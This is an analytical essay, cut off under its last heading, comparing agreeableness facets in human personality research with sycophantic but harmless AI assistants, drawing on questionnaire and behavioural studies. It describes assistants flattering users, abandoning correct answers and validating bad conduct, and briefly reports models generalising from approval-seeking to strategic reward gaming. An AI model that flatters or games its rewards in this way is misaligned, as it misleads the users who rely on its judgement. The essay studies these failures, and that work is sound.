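# Agreeableness Facets in Human Personality as a Model for Sycophantic but Harmless AI Assistants

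## Sycophantic but harmless assistants and the comparison with agreeable people

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast quantities of human writing and then trained further to give useful answers. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to sacrifice accuracy or users' interests by telling them what they want to hear, whether through agreement, praise or validation. Harmlessness is its disposition not to cause or assist serious harm. An assistant can be both sycophantic and harmless if, for example, it confirms a user's wrong answer but refuses to explain how to build a bomb.

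Agreeableness is a personality trait that runs from cooperative, kind and trusting to antagonistic and callous. It consists of narrower facets that do not always occur together. A person can give way in nearly every argument and still refuse to take part in anything cruel. The proposal is that a sycophantic but harmless assistant resembles such a person, perhaps closely enough for developers to learn something about assistants from research on agreeable people.

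Suppose a user asks an assistant to approve a plan for a meal-delivery business that, by the plan's own figures, loses money on every order. The assistant calls the plan exciting and full of potential. The user then asks for help injuring the owner of a rival firm, and the assistant refuses.

### What counts as sycophancy

The dictionary defines a sycophant as someone who flatters the powerful for personal advantage. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive, as *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found in a review of 70 papers. Researchers instead treat sycophancy as a pattern in what a model writes, which is sensible because nobody can observe a model's intent directly. But this leaves out the detail a psychologist would ask about first, because flattering for gain and giving in to keep the peace are quite different habits in people.

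The most familiar form of sycophancy is agreement with a false claim. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model repeats the 5 although it would otherwise have answered 6. Another form is undeserved praise, which can occur without agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, in which the model adopts the user's position, from praise, in which it rates the position, the work or the person highly. Most of the excessive praise in that study was for things users had produced, as with the meal-delivery plan.

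A sycophantic assistant can also validate a user's conduct, for example by telling someone who describes having treated a friend badly that anyone would have done the same. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the wider pattern social sycophancy and define it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the image of themselves that people want to keep up.

Agreement is not a fault in itself. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. If the meal-delivery plan were sound, the same warm words would be accurate feedback. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise accepts politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy, and treats support for the user as sycophantic only when it displaces independent judgement. In its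 Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" when users ask for a critique. In one example, about a haiku on fast food in a hotel room, the assistant may enjoy the poem but should mention that its lines do not follow the 5-7-5 pattern.

Researchers agree more that sycophancy is a problem than on what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% called it a significant problem in current systems. But the experts differed widely when rating 24 specific behaviours. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 means perfect consistency. Most rated flattery as sycophantic, while a deferential tone received a nearly neutral score. Results also depend on the test used. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models abandon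 answers under factual challenge, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which covers social validation. Anyone matching sycophancy to one part of human personality should therefore first specify which kind of sycophancy they mean.

(The comparison with personality is already in the vocabulary, incidentally. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that one pair of researchers changed their term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper in 2024. A change of label is no evidence that the two things share a structure.)

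### Harmlessness is wider than refusal

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gave an early definition of harmlessness. It said an assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory, should politely refuse to aid dangerous acts, and should recognise when its advice is sensitive or consequential and then act with modesty and care. The refusal in the running example satisfies the clause on dangerous acts. The praise for the plan arguably breaks the clause on advice, since the user may put their savings into the business.

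Refusal gets most of the attention because it is easy to provoke and to count. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, paid workers to try to lure a model into toxic language or into helping with things like a bank robbery. The workers compared pairs of responses, and those comparisons supplied the training signal. Anthropic's current account of harm is much broader. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's statement of the character it intends for its models, includes psychological and financial harm to users and treats sycophancy as a failure of concern for the user's wellbeing. In a case close to the running example, it says Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who wants the knife to kill their sister.

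Sycophancy can do harm that refusal tests would not detect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to resolve it. They also trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

So "harmless" in "sycophantic but harmless" can only mean that the assistant refuses plainly harmful requests. Even this may not be one disposition. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results of 81 models on HarmBench, a set of about 400 prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour, and found that it could not. A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results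 better than the best single-tendency model (an error of 0.258 against 0.322). Part of this is unsurprising, since declining to reproduce a copyrighted text has little to do with declining to help injure someone. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a refusal rate as a measure of moral firmness.

### Traits, facets and correlations

A trait is a lasting tendency that people have to different degrees. The most widely used set of traits is the Big Five: openness (curiosity and willingness to entertain new ideas), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and other negative emotions). Psychologists usually measure a trait with a questionnaire on which people rate how well statements describe them. For agreeableness, these might describe being on good terms with nearly everyone or taking no interest in other people's problems. The researcher reverses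 the scoring of the unkind statements and adds up the ratings. The total is the trait score, which places a person relative to other people rather than sorting them into a type.

A correlation describes how closely two scores go together across a group. If z₁ and z₂ are the distances of a person's two scores above or below the group average, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), the correlation r is the average of z₁ × z₂ over everyone in the group. It runs from −1, where a high score on one always comes with a correspondingly low score on the other, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to 1, where z₁ and z₂ are equal for every person.

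Agreeableness, like other broad traits, is a cluster of narrower tendencies that correlate positively but imperfectly, so it is not unusual for a person to be high on one and low on another. If two tendencies correlate at r = 0.5 and their scores follow a bell curve, a third of the people who are above average on one are below average on the other. At r = 0.3, the share is two in five.

Psychologists call these narrower tendencies facets, and each has its own scale. The psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae gave agreeableness six in their 1992 questionnaire (others divide the trait differently):

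- Trust: believing that other people mean well.
- Straightforwardness: being frank and sincere, as opposed to manipulative or flattering.
- Altruism: active concern for others and willingness to help them.
- Compliance: giving way in conflict instead of contesting.
- Modesty: not thinking or presenting oneself as better than others.
- Tender-mindedness: letting sympathy guide one's judgements and attitudes.

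"Compliance" here means only the agreeableness facet, although AI researchers often use the word for carrying out a request, including a harmful one. The facet is the obvious counterpart of a model changing its answer from 6 to 5 when the user insists. Praise for a bad plan is harder to equate with high agreeableness, because a flatterer scores low on the straightforwardness facet and so, other things equal, lower on agreeableness as a whole. If the assistant in the running example were a person, it might score high on compliance and low on straightforwardness, so it would be a mistake to call it simply "too agreeable".

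A correlation across a group also does not show what will happen within one member of it. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, but gaining weight does not make a person taller. For language models, the group could be many different models, one model under many personas (the characters that training or a prompt can give it), or one model at successive stages of training, and the correlation could easily differ between these groups.

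### Three strengths of the proposal

In its weakest form, the proposal is a useful analogy. Agreeable people show that someone can be both yielding and morally firm, which is a reason to measure the two separately in assistants as well. Hardly any single result could refute this, but the analogy could be misleading or unnecessary. It would be misleading if people assumed from it that an assistant that refuses to injure a rival must also care whether the user goes bankrupt. It would be unnecessary if a simpler explanation were enough, and there is one available. Perhaps human approval rewards flattery, a separate set of examples teaches refusal, and personality has nothing to do with it. In 2022, an Anthropic team collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to lure into harmful responses.

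In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that learning from human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. The evidence from preference data is weaker than that figure suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the responses that people preferred with the alternatives in three datasets. People preferred the more validating response more often, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

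A stronger claim is that models have the same facet structure as people. If so, scores from enough models or personas on traits like compliance, straightforwardness and altruism should correlate as they do in humans. It would count against this claim if all desirable qualities rose and fell together as a single dimension, if they separated along lines unknown in people, or if questionnaire scores failed to predict how a model responds to a bad business plan. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* offers some loose early support. It reports that intervening on a model's internal activity can strengthen or weaken sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise independently. This shows that sycophancy has separable parts, but not that they match the human facets, since any two behaviours might turn out to be separable.

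*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) examines personality more directly. More agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models but less sycophantic in one, GPT-OSS 20B (r = −0.475). The comparison used agreeableness as a whole, so it cannot identify which facet is responsible.

The strongest form of the proposal also claims that models learned the structure of agreeableness from human text, and that the effects of training follow it. If characters who flatter also tend to be gentle in human writing, then training a model to flatter less might make it less gentle. Testing this requires experiments that change one tendency and measure the others, because observing finished models cannot settle it. The claim fails if the side effects do not follow the human correlations, or if sycophancy tracks whatever training rewards. Askell and colleagues report that teaching Claude even quite narrow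 behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. They suggest that a rigid rule to recommend professional help might generalise into a character that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This is a developer's stated understanding, presented without data, and it supports spillover in general, not the more specific claim that spillover follows the structure of agreeableness.

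### Why the answer matters for training

If sycophancy corresponds to a single facet of agreeableness, the assistant's praise for the meal-delivery plan need not be a sign of bad character. Developers could train the assistant to point out that the plan loses money on every order without changing its kindness or its refusal to help injure anyone. If sycophancy is part of a wider trait, the same training might make the assistant colder or less reluctant to do harm. The effect could also run the other way. Ye and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, especially towards users who expressed vulnerability.

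Sycophancy might resemble low straightforwardness more than high compliance, which would make it closer to manipulation than to niceness. Ye and colleagues describe experiments by Denison and colleagues in which models that had learned to seek approval in simple settings went on to more strategic ways of getting reward, and standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent this. If sycophancy works this way, the assistant's flattering verdict on the plan is a warning sign, and the refusal that follows is less reassuring than it seems. A developer who removes the flattery would want to repeat the second request and check how the assistant now treats a user in distress.

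## Questionnaire studies: how agreeableness divides

Hundreds of thousands of people have answered questions about how easily they give way and how much they flatter. On the whole, those who give way easily don't also tend to flatter, and people who avoid conflict describe themselves as somewhat more sincere than average. So an assistant that drops correct answers under pressure and also praises bad plans combines two tendencies that occur together in people less often than they would by chance, though the combination isn't very rare.

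### How researchers find facets

An item is a statement on a questionnaire. Agreeing with the item "Love a good fight", for example, lowers a person's score for compliance. Costa and McCrae's questionnaire has 240 items, eight for each of thirty facets. They chose the facets by reviewing earlier research, so the six under agreeableness began as a proposal rather than a statistical result.

The questionnaire is a commercial product. Researchers who want a free one often use scales from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), where compliance is called Cooperation, straightforwardness Morality and tender-mindedness Sympathy. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, describes how the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built them. For each facet, Goldberg searched 1,252 items for those that correlated more with people's scores on that facet than with their scores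 on any other. He then read the best candidates and removed near-duplicates and items that did not fit "a coherent story". Finally, he replaced any item that made the scale less consistent. The ten-item scales correlate with the commercial scales at 0.73 on average, or 0.94 after a correction for measurement error, which makes them close copies. Johnson later cut them to four items each, using answers from 21,588 people.

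To find out how facets group together, researchers use factor analysis. It assumes that the correlations among many scores come from a few unobserved quantities, called factors. With a single factor F, a person's standardised score on facet i is

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

where λᵢ is the facet's loading, meaning how strongly it reflects the factor, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that facet. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two facets is the product of their loadings, λᵢ × λⱼ. The computer searches for the loadings whose products come closest to the correlations in the data.

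Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, fitted a model of this kind to the answers of 320,128 Americans who had visited a website for feedback on their personality. The loadings on agreeableness were 0.91 for altruism, 0.78 for sympathy, 0.64 for cooperation, 0.63 for morality, 0.42 for trust and 0.13 for modesty. Cooperation and morality are the IPIP counterparts of compliance and straightforwardness. The model implies a correlation of 0.64 × 0.63 = 0.40 between these two facets, and of 0.58 between cooperation and altruism.

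Modesty barely fits this measure of agreeableness. Two of its four items, about thinking highly of oneself and thinking oneself better than others, were almost unrelated to the rest of agreeableness. These items may measure self-esteem as much as humility.

There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. First, the model fitted the data only tolerably, and a model with one general factor cannot represent a specific link between two facets, because it attributes every correlation to agreeableness as a whole. Second, the data are self-reported. Kajonius and Johnson added four made-up items, unrelated to one another, to a model of agreeableness. The items' loadings should have been near zero but averaged 0.18, and the researchers estimated from this that almost 4% of the variance in agreeableness might come from the way people answer questionnaires. Some people want to look good, and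 some agree with whatever statement they are given. Agreeing with everything could inflate the correlation between cooperation and morality, because "Love a good fight" counts against cooperation and "Cheat to get ahead" counts against morality, so someone who agrees with both will look both quarrelsome and dishonest.

### Compassion and politeness

*Between Facets and Domains* (DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson, 2007) allowed for more than one factor within agreeableness. It used data from 481 adults in Oregon who had completed Costa and McCrae's questionnaire and a longer one. The longer questionnaire's facets came from an algorithm designed to cover each trait more evenly. Together the two questionnaires gave fifteen facets of agreeableness.

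To decide how many factors to keep, the researchers removed components from the data one at a time and averaged the squared correlations that remained. This average falls as long as each component removes something the facets share, and rises once little but noise is left. For agreeableness, it fell from 0.175 to 0.044 after one component and 0.028 after two, then rose to 0.031 after three. Two factors were therefore the best choice by this measure, but three would have been nearly as good.

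DeYoung and colleagues named the two factors compassion and politeness and called them aspects, a level between the facets and the whole trait. Compassion covers sympathy and interest in other people's feelings. Politeness is more mixed, covering both deferring to others and not exploiting them. Its items include "Respect authority", "Hate to seem pushy" and "Take advantage of others", the last of which is scored in reverse.

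The two factors correlated at 0.54. The researchers then built short scales to measure them, and the scales correlated at 0.43 in the Oregon sample and 0.45 among 480 Canadian students. These correlations are lower partly because the researchers had discarded items that related about equally to both factors. A correlation of about 0.50 is a fair summary.

Politeness and compassion also differ in their relation to assertiveness, an aspect of extraversion. More polite people were less assertive (r = −0.29 in Oregon and −0.15 among the students), while more compassionate people were slightly more assertive (r = 0.10 and 0.22).

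### Compliance belongs with straightforwardness

The simplest version of the proposal about assistants would sort Costa and McCrae's facets into a yielding pair (compliance and modesty) and a moral pair (altruism and straightforwardness). Sycophancy would be an excess of the yielding pair, and harmlessness would depend on the moral pair.

People do not divide this way. DeYoung and colleagues give these figures for the six facets, which are best read as the correlation of each facet with each aspect:

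| Facet | Compassion | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Straightforwardness | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Modesty | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Altruism | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Tender-mindedness | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Trust | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Straightforwardness and compliance both fall under politeness. Altruism is split evenly between compassion and politeness, and DeYoung and colleagues warn that Costa and McCrae's questionnaire has no facet that clearly separates the two. The overlap between politeness and compassion can explain the 0.35 correlation between compliance and compassion. Compliance correlates with politeness at 0.71 and politeness with compassion at 0.54, so one would expect a correlation of about 0.71 × 0.54 = 0.38 even without a direct link.

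The two-factor solution also implies a correlation for every pair of facets. For compliance, the implied correlation is 0.48 with straightforwardness, 0.44 with altruism and 0.31 with modesty. For altruism and straightforwardness, it is 0.40. Of these three facets, modesty is the furthest from compliance, though under the tidy split it would be the closest. Whether compliance is closer to straightforwardness or to altruism is uncertain, because a gap of 0.04 means little in a sample of 481, and the much larger study by Kajonius and Johnson put cooperation closer to altruism than to morality. All of these correlations are positive in both studies.

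The human correlation therefore fits a person who is yielding, sincere and kind better than one who is yielding but insincere. This supports the comparison if the assistant's only fault is that it gives in, but weakens it if the assistant also flatters.

### How many people are mismatched

The one-in-three rate of mismatch at a correlation of 0.5 comes from a general formula. If two traits follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of the bell curve) with correlation r, the probability that a person is above the median on both is

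P(both above) = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π

The formula can be derived geometrically by plotting each person as a point, with one trait on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. A correlation makes the cloud of points oval. Stretching and slanting the plot until the cloud is round turns the quadrant where both scores are above the median into a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Because the round cloud is the same in every direction, the wedge's share of the population is its angle divided by a full turn, 2π.

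For r = 0.50, arcsin(r) is π/6, so the probability of being above the median on both traits is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. By symmetry, another third of people are below the median on both. The remaining third are above the median on one trait and below it on the other, split equally between the two combinations.

Compliance and straightforwardness correlate at close to 0.50, so about one person in six scores above the median on compliance and below the median on straightforwardness, compared with one in four if the facets were unrelated. People who give in to a colleague's bad idea and then praise it insincerely to the boss are therefore not rare.

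Extreme combinations, however, are rare. At the same correlation, only about 7 people in 10,000 are in the top tenth for compliance and the bottom tenth for straightforwardness, compared with 100 in 10,000 if the facets were unrelated. An assistant that abandoned nearly every answer when challenged and insincerely praised nearly every plan would therefore have few human counterparts.

The more benign combination, high compliance with high altruism, is common. Given the implied correlation of 0.44 between the two, 32% of people are above the median on both, while 18% are above the median for compliance but below it for altruism. However, above-median altruism is a weak stand-in for firm moral limits, because a questionnaire about enjoying helping others does not establish what a person would refuse to do.

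### Flattery for gain and yielding for peace

Straightforwardness and compliance may not belong together in every model of agreeableness. Crowe, Lynam and Miller (2018), in *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures*, started from individual items instead of predefined facets. They gave 1,205 people 131 items from 22 existing scales, analysed 104 of the items, and extracted first one factor and then successively more. They settled on five: compassion, morality, trust, affability and modesty. None is called compliance, though compliance probably fits best under affability. Because morality is a separate factor, a measure based on these five could score someone as pleasant to deal with but dishonest. The factors also differed noticeably in how they related to the outside variables the researchers checked, which is a reason not to combine them into one score.

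The HEXACO model goes further and places sincerity outside agreeableness. It has six traits and grew out of studies of the adjectives that people in many languages use to describe one another. The sixth trait, Honesty-Humility, comprises sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. Agreeableness comprises forgiveness, gentleness, flexibility and patience.

The items show what this separation achieves. The questionnaire that Ashton and Lee (2009) published in *The HEXACO–60* has ten items for each trait, and six of its sixty items come close to sycophancy:

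| Statement, in paraphrase | Facet | Sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|
| I wouldn't flatter anyone to get a raise or promotion | Sincerity | Disagree |
| I laugh at people's worst jokes if I want something from them | Sincerity | Agree |
| I wouldn't pretend to like someone in order to get favours | Sincerity | Disagree |
| I am flexible in my opinions when others disagree | Flexibility | Agree |
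| If people say I am wrong, I start by arguing | Flexibility | Disagree |
| I rarely criticise, even when people make many mistakes | Gentleness | Agree |

Every sincerity item mentions something the flatterer wants. Another Honesty-Humility item, from the samples in UBC Sauder's *HEXACO Personality Inventory (HEXACO PI)*, is about acting very nicely towards a person one dislikes in order to get something. The flexibility and gentleness items mention no reward. So in the model, flattery for gain falls under low Honesty-Humility, and yielding to keep the peace falls under high agreeableness. Lee and Ashton write in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* that people high in flexibility accommodate others' suggestions "even when these may be unreasonable", which would also reasonably describe an assistant that changes its 6 to a 5.

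(One familiar behaviour falls between the two. Nothing among the sixty items covers false praise given out of kindness. The gentleness item is about not criticising, and keeping quiet about a hopeless business plan is a good deal less than calling it exciting.)

Ashton and Lee found that Honesty-Humility and agreeableness correlated at 0.26 among 936 students and at 0.25 among 734 adults in Oregon. The correlation reached 0.37 on the longer version of the questionnaire. About 42% of people above the median for agreeableness are below it for Honesty-Humility if the correlation is 0.26, and 38% if it is 0.37. Such mismatches are more common than those between compliance and straightforwardness. However, these figures are for whole traits, and the correlation between sincerity and flexibility might be stronger or weaker. Items within Honesty-Humility correlated with one another at only 0.27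 on average in the student sample, so a person's answer about flattery only weakly predicts their answers about bribes and luxury goods.

An ordinary Big Five agreeableness score mixes HEXACO agreeableness with Honesty-Humility. Agreeableness on a short form of Costa and McCrae's questionnaire correlated with HEXACO agreeableness at 0.57 among students and 0.51 in the Oregon sample, and with Honesty-Humility at 0.41 and 0.34 respectively. A researcher who reports only that a person or a persona is "high in agreeableness" therefore does not tell readers whether they are soft, honest or both.

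Ashton and Lee had 462 students describe themselves and had a close acquaintance of each student describe them independently. The two descriptions correlated at 0.54 for Honesty-Humility and 0.50 for agreeableness, so people are not simply inventing their answers. Flatterers' reports about their own flattery could still be false, because a skilled flatterer would have deceived the acquaintance too.

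### One trait or two

The disagreement between the two schools is not settled. DeYoung and colleagues suggested that no sixth trait was needed, because straightforwardness and modesty mark both their politeness aspect and Honesty-Humility. But compliance also marks politeness, while its nearest relative in HEXACO, flexibility, stays under agreeableness. The researchers therefore disagree about whether compliance belongs with straightforwardness and modesty, which is the question that matters for sycophancy. Replication Index's *The Structure of Agreeableness* (2020), a post on a psychology research blog, describes a special issue of the *European Journal of Personality* in which prominent researchers argued over the two models, and criticizes the issue for offering no empirical solution.

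Part of the trouble is that factor analysis does not give a unique answer. After extracting factors, a researcher rotates them by choosing new axes through the same set of points. As Replication Index explains elsewhere, different rotations give different loadings but fit the data equally well. Researchers usually prefer the rotation in which each item loads strongly on few factors, because it is the easiest to interpret. Compliance and straightforwardness can lie close to the same axis under one rotation and nearer to different axes under another, but the correlation between them stays the same. For the comparison with assistants, it is therefore safer to rely on that correlation than on the names of the factors.

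It is also a reason not to picture politeness as a component inside a person. Three people could have identical politeness scores even if one yields because conflict frightens them, another because they respect the other side, and a third because they don't care who wins. Twin data do hint at a distinct genetic influence on politeness. Jang and colleagues found two genetic factors behind the facets of agreeableness, and DeYoung and colleagues estimated people's scores on those factors and compared them with the aspects. With compassion held constant, politeness correlated with one factor at 0.65 using estimates from Canadian twins and 0.52 using German ones. As DeYoung and colleagues had predicted, compassion matched neither factor as closely, because Costa and McCrae's questionnaire measures it poorly. But even a distinct genetic influence on politeness would not show how learning to argue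 back affects a timid person's sincerity or kindness.

### Where sycophancy could fit

High compliance is the obvious counterpart of sycophantic agreement, but the match is loose. Compliance scales are largely about quarrelling, and a person can decline to quarrel without changing their answer. Someone who says "I still get 6, but have another look" is compliant in Costa and McCrae's sense. The HEXACO flexibility facet is a closer match because it includes giving up one's opinion. High compliance is still the easiest facet score to reconcile with harmlessness, since compliant people tend to be kinder and more sincere than average.

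Undeserved praise looks more like low straightforwardness, at least if the assistant has some internal indication that the plan loses money. This classification is more worrying because low straightforwardness tends to accompany low altruism. At the implied correlation of 0.40, about 63% of people below the median for straightforwardness are also below it for altruism. If assistants had the human structure, one that flattered more would tend to be less altruistic, and its refusal to help injure the owner of a rival firm would need a separate explanation.

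An assistant that tells a user they were right to treat a friend badly might instead have too much compassion. In people, that would be the most charitable explanation, because compassion is associated with politeness and altruism. But the questionnaires cannot really measure excess compassion. They set no point at which a high score becomes too high, and no item in DeYoung and colleagues' compassion scale is about telling people what they want to hear. Compassionate people are also, if anything, a little more assertive than others, so a high score alone would not explain why the assistant failed to mention the friend's side of the story. Something else, such as low assertiveness, would have to be involved.

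Low Honesty-Humility is the most worrying possibility. The trait covers stealing, bribery and counterfeit money as well as flattery, so a person who flatters because of it is more likely than average to have other bad habits. It is also the hardest possibility to establish for an assistant, because every sincerity item depends on a motive. A compliment counts against sincerity if it is meant to win a promotion, but not if it is meant to cheer someone up. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent to a promotion is the approval that training rewards. Reading its answers will not show whether it is seeking that approval or being kind in a misplaced way. Testing this would require varying what the assistant stands to gain and checking whether its flattery changes.

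## Behavioural studies: who yields, flatters and tells kind lies

Psychologists have put people in situations where giving in, flattering or telling a comforting lie was the easy thing to do, and varied who would benefit or how sorry participants felt for someone. The questionnaire results made sycophancy look like too much compliance or too little straightforwardness, but the experiments suggest that compassion plays a larger part than those results indicated. Their evidence on compliance is limited because researchers mostly measured agreeableness as a whole or divided it only into compassion and politeness.

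### Dividing money and compensating victims

In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the decision. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, gave 340 American online workers ten points each to divide, with each point worth ten cents. The workers gave away 34% on average, and 28% of them gave nothing.

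The participants then watched as bystanders while player A, who had ten points, passed between zero and five of them to player B, who had none. Each participant had five points of their own. Half could spend them to punish A, who lost three points for every point spent. The other half could spend them to compensate B, who gained three for each one. If A kept everything and a participant spent two points on B, B would finish with six points and the participant with three.

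Politeness correlated with giving in the dictator game at 0.20. Compassion correlated with it at 0.13, but at only 0.03 with politeness held constant. Compassion was the better predictor of compensating a mistreated B, at 0.27 compared with 0.11 for politeness. It did not reliably predict spending on a B who had received a fair half, so compassionate people were probably responding to the mistreatment and not just handing out points. Neither aspect predicted punishment well.

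So polite people shared their own money fairly, but once compassion was accounted for, they were no more likely than others to help a stranger whom someone else had cheated. The assistant isn't cheating the user with the meal-delivery plan, but it can see that the plan loses money on every order. Human-like politeness might stop it from taking advantage of the user without prompting it to speak up.

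An earlier pair of studies separates the two aspects less clearly. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016), in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, had 304 people play for imaginary money and 256 play for real money. They concluded that politeness predicted giving and compassion did not, but in the basic dictator game with real money, each aspect correlated with giving at 0.17. Politeness was the stronger predictor only after adjusting for the overlap between the two aspects, and in the imaginary-money version only after also adjusting for gender. The 2017 compensation result is therefore better evidence that politeness and compassion differ.

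The 2016 studies also included a "generosity game", in which participants chose how much a partner received while their own payment stayed fixed. Honesty-Humility, the HEXACO trait that covers sincerity and fairness, correlated with giving at 0.30 in the paid dictator game and −0.04 in the paid generosity game. People low on this trait tended to give less than others only when giving reduced their own payment. If flattery for gain works similarly, it should stop when the flatterer has nothing to gain.

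All of these effects are small. At a correlation of 0.20, about 56 of every 100 people above the median for politeness would also be above the median for giving, compared with 50 by chance. Participants played with strangers for stakes of about a dollar. Zhao and colleagues endorse an older argument that such games reveal more about etiquette than about altruism.

### Kind lies about a bad essay

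The human experiment closest to the meal-delivery plan is in *Lying Because We Care* (Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis, 2017). In it, 396 students read a poorly written essay on why its writer should be admitted to a graduate program, and rated it in private. They then read a message from the writer about either the recent death of a cousin or a trip to the grocery store, and rated the essay again, knowing the writer would see these ratings. The study measured lying as the increase from the private rating to the shared one. This is a good design because a kind person who simply liked the essay would rate it highly both times, and so would not be counted as lying.

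Students who had read about groceries raised their ratings by 2.1 points out of 100, and those who had read about the death raised them by 5.4. The gap between these averages was 0.37 standard deviations (d = 0.37), which means that a random student from the bereavement group would inflate more than one from the grocery group about 60% of the time. The bereaved author's average rating rose only from 25 to 30, so the author would still have learned that the essay was bad.

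Neither compliance nor personal gain explains this inflation well. The essay's writer didn't argue with anyone, so the students had no conflict to give way in, and the writer would not learn who had given the ratings. The students inflated their ratings even though the researchers had told them that their feedback would help the writer improve the essay before entering it in a contest for a small prize. Those in the bereavement group placed more importance on preventing hurt feelings, which partly accounted for the extra inflation, but they placed no less importance on honesty or on helping the writer improve.

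The HEXACO questionnaire missed this kind of false praise, given out of kindness. Such praise also makes it less surprising that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic.

Feeling sorry for someone is a passing state, however, unlike an agreeable personality. In a second study, Lupoli and colleagues measured compassion as a trait in 139 online workers, who then rated a bad essay in the same way. The correlation between compassion and rating inflation was 0.18. Workers at least one standard deviation above the average for compassion raised their ratings by 6.0 points, and even those at least one standard deviation below raised them by 4.2.

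The private ratings differed more. Before giving any feedback the author would see, the highly compassionate workers rated the essay 44 out of 100, while the least compassionate rated it 37. The researchers did not test this difference, and few of the 139 workers were at either extreme. But the difference suggests that some of the generous feedback from compassionate people is sincere.

Compassionate workers also said they cared more about being honest (r = 0.19), helping the author improve (0.23) and preventing hurt feelings (0.27). These aims conflict when the essay is bad. Workers who cared more about honesty inflated less (r = −0.30), a stronger relation than that between compassion and inflation. Strengthening a kind person's commitment to honesty might therefore improve their feedback more than making them less kind, but a correlation in one small sample is weak evidence for this.

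A third study tested whether compassion makes people dishonest in general. In it, 432 students saw either pictures and a film of suffering or neutral material, then repeatedly reported whether a square contained more dots on the left or on the right. Answering "right" earned ten times as much as answering "left", whether or not it was true. Some students earned the money for a charity that provides mosquito nets, and others earned it for themselves.

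When there were clearly more dots on the left and the charity stood to gain, students who had seen the suffering answered "right" 63.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the others (d = 0.28). When they were earning for themselves, the figures were 53.8% and 57.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Compassion increased lying only on someone else's behalf. This is some evidence that kind lies don't lead to selfish ones, but the experiment lasted a single session, so it could not track how habits form.

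Other people often approve of such lies. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical*, found across three studies that lying to help others improved people's view of the liar's moral character. According to Lupoli and colleagues, a helpful lie can increase trust when it brings the listener a clear economic benefit, but it can reduce trust when the listener does not think its benefits clearly outweigh those of honesty. Explaining that one meant well may then do little to restore trust. People seem likely to resent false praise for a loss-making business, at least once they have seen the accounts.

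The essay experiments don't show what compassionate people do when the truth matters a great deal. Only a small prize was at stake, which gave participants little reason to hurt a grieving stranger. Lupoli and colleagues suggest that compassion might favour honesty if the future benefits were large enough, but they didn't test this. They also didn't ask participants whether they considered their own feedback dishonest.

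### Lenient ratings

Marking other people's work can also tempt people to be generous, even when there is no sad story. *Conscientiousness and agreeableness as predictors of rating leniency* (Bernardin, Cooke and Villanova, 2000) reports on 111 students who evaluated their peers. More agreeable students gave higher ratings (r = 0.33) and more conscientious students gave lower ones (r = −0.37). The highest ratings came from students high in agreeableness and low in conscientiousness.

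A correlation of 0.33 is large by the standards of these studies, but it is hard to interpret. Bernardin and colleagues related the ratings to agreeableness as a whole, so compassion, compliance or trust could be responsible. Trust would be a more innocent explanation than the other two, because a person who believes the best of others may sincerely give them high marks. Unlike the essay experiments, this study had no private ratings for comparison, so the high marks might not be inflated.

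The result for conscientiousness suggests an explanation unrelated to niceness. Finding faults in someone's work and defending a low mark both take effort, which a careless rater can skip. Likewise, the assistant that called the meal-delivery plan exciting might not have worked through the figures. In that case, it did not tell the user what they wanted to hear while knowing better, and making it less agreeable would not fix its arithmetic.

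### Agreeing with a wrong majority

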